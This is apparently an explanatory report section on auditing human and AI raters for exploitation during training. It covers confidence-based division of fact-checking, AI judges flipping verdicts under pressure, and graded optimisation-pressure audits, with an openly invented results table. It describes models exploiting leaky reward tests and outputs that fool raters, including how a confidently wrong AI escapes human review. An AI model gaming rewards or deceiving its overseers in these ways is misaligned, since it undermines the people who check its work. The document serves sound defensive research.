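An independent check on the facts is the most direct protection, because it doesn't depend on how an output looks. A developer can run a program on hidden tests, weigh an object that a robot claims to have moved, or have specialists establish an answer before raters see the question. Such checks work only where there is a fact to establish, and they can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on imperfect programming tests, found that even strengthened tests rejected some correct programs.

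Obtaining known answers also costs more than collecting quick ratings. A developer can limit the expense by checking only a random sample of ratings, which is enough to estimate how often raters are wrong but leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested two ways of using AI to support raters. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had established the correct labels. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of ordinary raters.

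The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its valid answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving only those sentences to people therefore improved the overall result:

$$87.7\% + \frac{280}{1918}\,(71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 89.3\%$$

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

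The researchers then tested which kind of AI help improved people's judgements of the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and did not make raters significantly worse on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

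The combined system reached 91.3% with the quotations and a majority vote. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, unaided raters were much more accurate than before, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Arguments for both sides may also reduce deference to an AI. *Confirmation bias* reports an earlier experiment with 192 people, in which participants who read AI arguments for each possible answer were more accurate on questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

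Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI may be harder to exploit than either alone, because a trick that works on one may fail on the other. Their results show that the two make partly different mistakes. But when the work is divided by the AI's confidence, people don't check the AI's confident verdicts. The paper's figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged alone. An exploit that makes the AI confidently wrong would never reach a human rater. Sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would help to catch such errors.

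Using an AI to check people's judgements would not help if both share the same weakness. Reward models, for instance, share people's preference for attractive faces. AI judges can also yield to pressure. When Wu told language models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Agreement between a person and an AI is strongest as evidence when the two have learned from different sources and examined different material.

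### An audit for exploitation

A rating team can test for exploitation by raising optimisation pressure in steps. For each request, it could take one random output, the output a reward model scores highest out of 16, and the output it scores highest out of 256. Alternatively, it could take outputs from versions of a model saved at intervals during training. Raters would judge outputs from every level in random order, under their usual conditions and without knowing which level each came from. Experts would judge the same outputs slowly, or the team would compare them with known answers. The experts should not see the quick ratings or the model's claims about its own success, since either could bias them.

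The following invented results show a worrying pattern. They assume that raters always accept 90% of correct outputs.

| Best-scoring of | Quick approval | Truly correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| 16 | 72% | 66% | 38% |
| 256 | 77% | 64% | 55% |

Approval rises at every step, but correctness rises and then falls, and raters accept a growing share of the wrong outputs. To test whether perception is responsible, the team would show new raters some of the accepted wrong outputs in plain type or from another angle. If the false positive rate then falls back, the original presentation was probably misleading people.

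A judge's false positive rate can also rise when training cannot reward fooling the judge. Guan and colleagues trained their simulated robot only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. Success rose from 67% to 97%, but the share of remaining held-cube failures that the judge accepted rose from 31% to 50%, because training had removed most of the obvious failures and the rim hid a larger share of those left. Undetected failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, so the robot had become safer overall.

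Comparing failures of the same type shows this effect. Before training, the judge accepted 86% of cubes held below the rim and 6% of those held higher. After training, it accepted 90% and 5%, so almost all of the increase came from the changed mix of failures. A rating team should therefore compare errors of the same type and difficulty. It could also select one set of outputs by predicted approval and a second set by known answers. If the first set exploits the raters, its false positive rate would rise more than the second's.

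Experiments should also check for other explanations. Raters may get tired or improve with practice, so each session should include outputs from all levels. If the answer key lists good outputs as bad, raters who accept them will seem mistaken, so experts should re-examine a sample of the apparent errors. Raters and experts may also apply different standards, particularly when the task is partly a matter of taste.

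*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an audit that measured no growth in the exploitation of faulty tests when small language models trained for 400 steps on short programming tasks. The paper warns that results could differ with longer tasks or larger models, and proposes watching for a rise in the frequency of wrong programs that earn a reward.

Auditing a better model requires checking more outputs, because only wrong outputs count towards the false positive rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 30% to 40%, a team needs about 350 wrong outputs at each level. That means checking about 1,750 outputs per level if 20% are wrong, but nearly 12,000 if only 3% are. Where correct answers are easy to compute, the team can find the wrong outputs first and mix them with enough correct ones that raters can't guess which are which.
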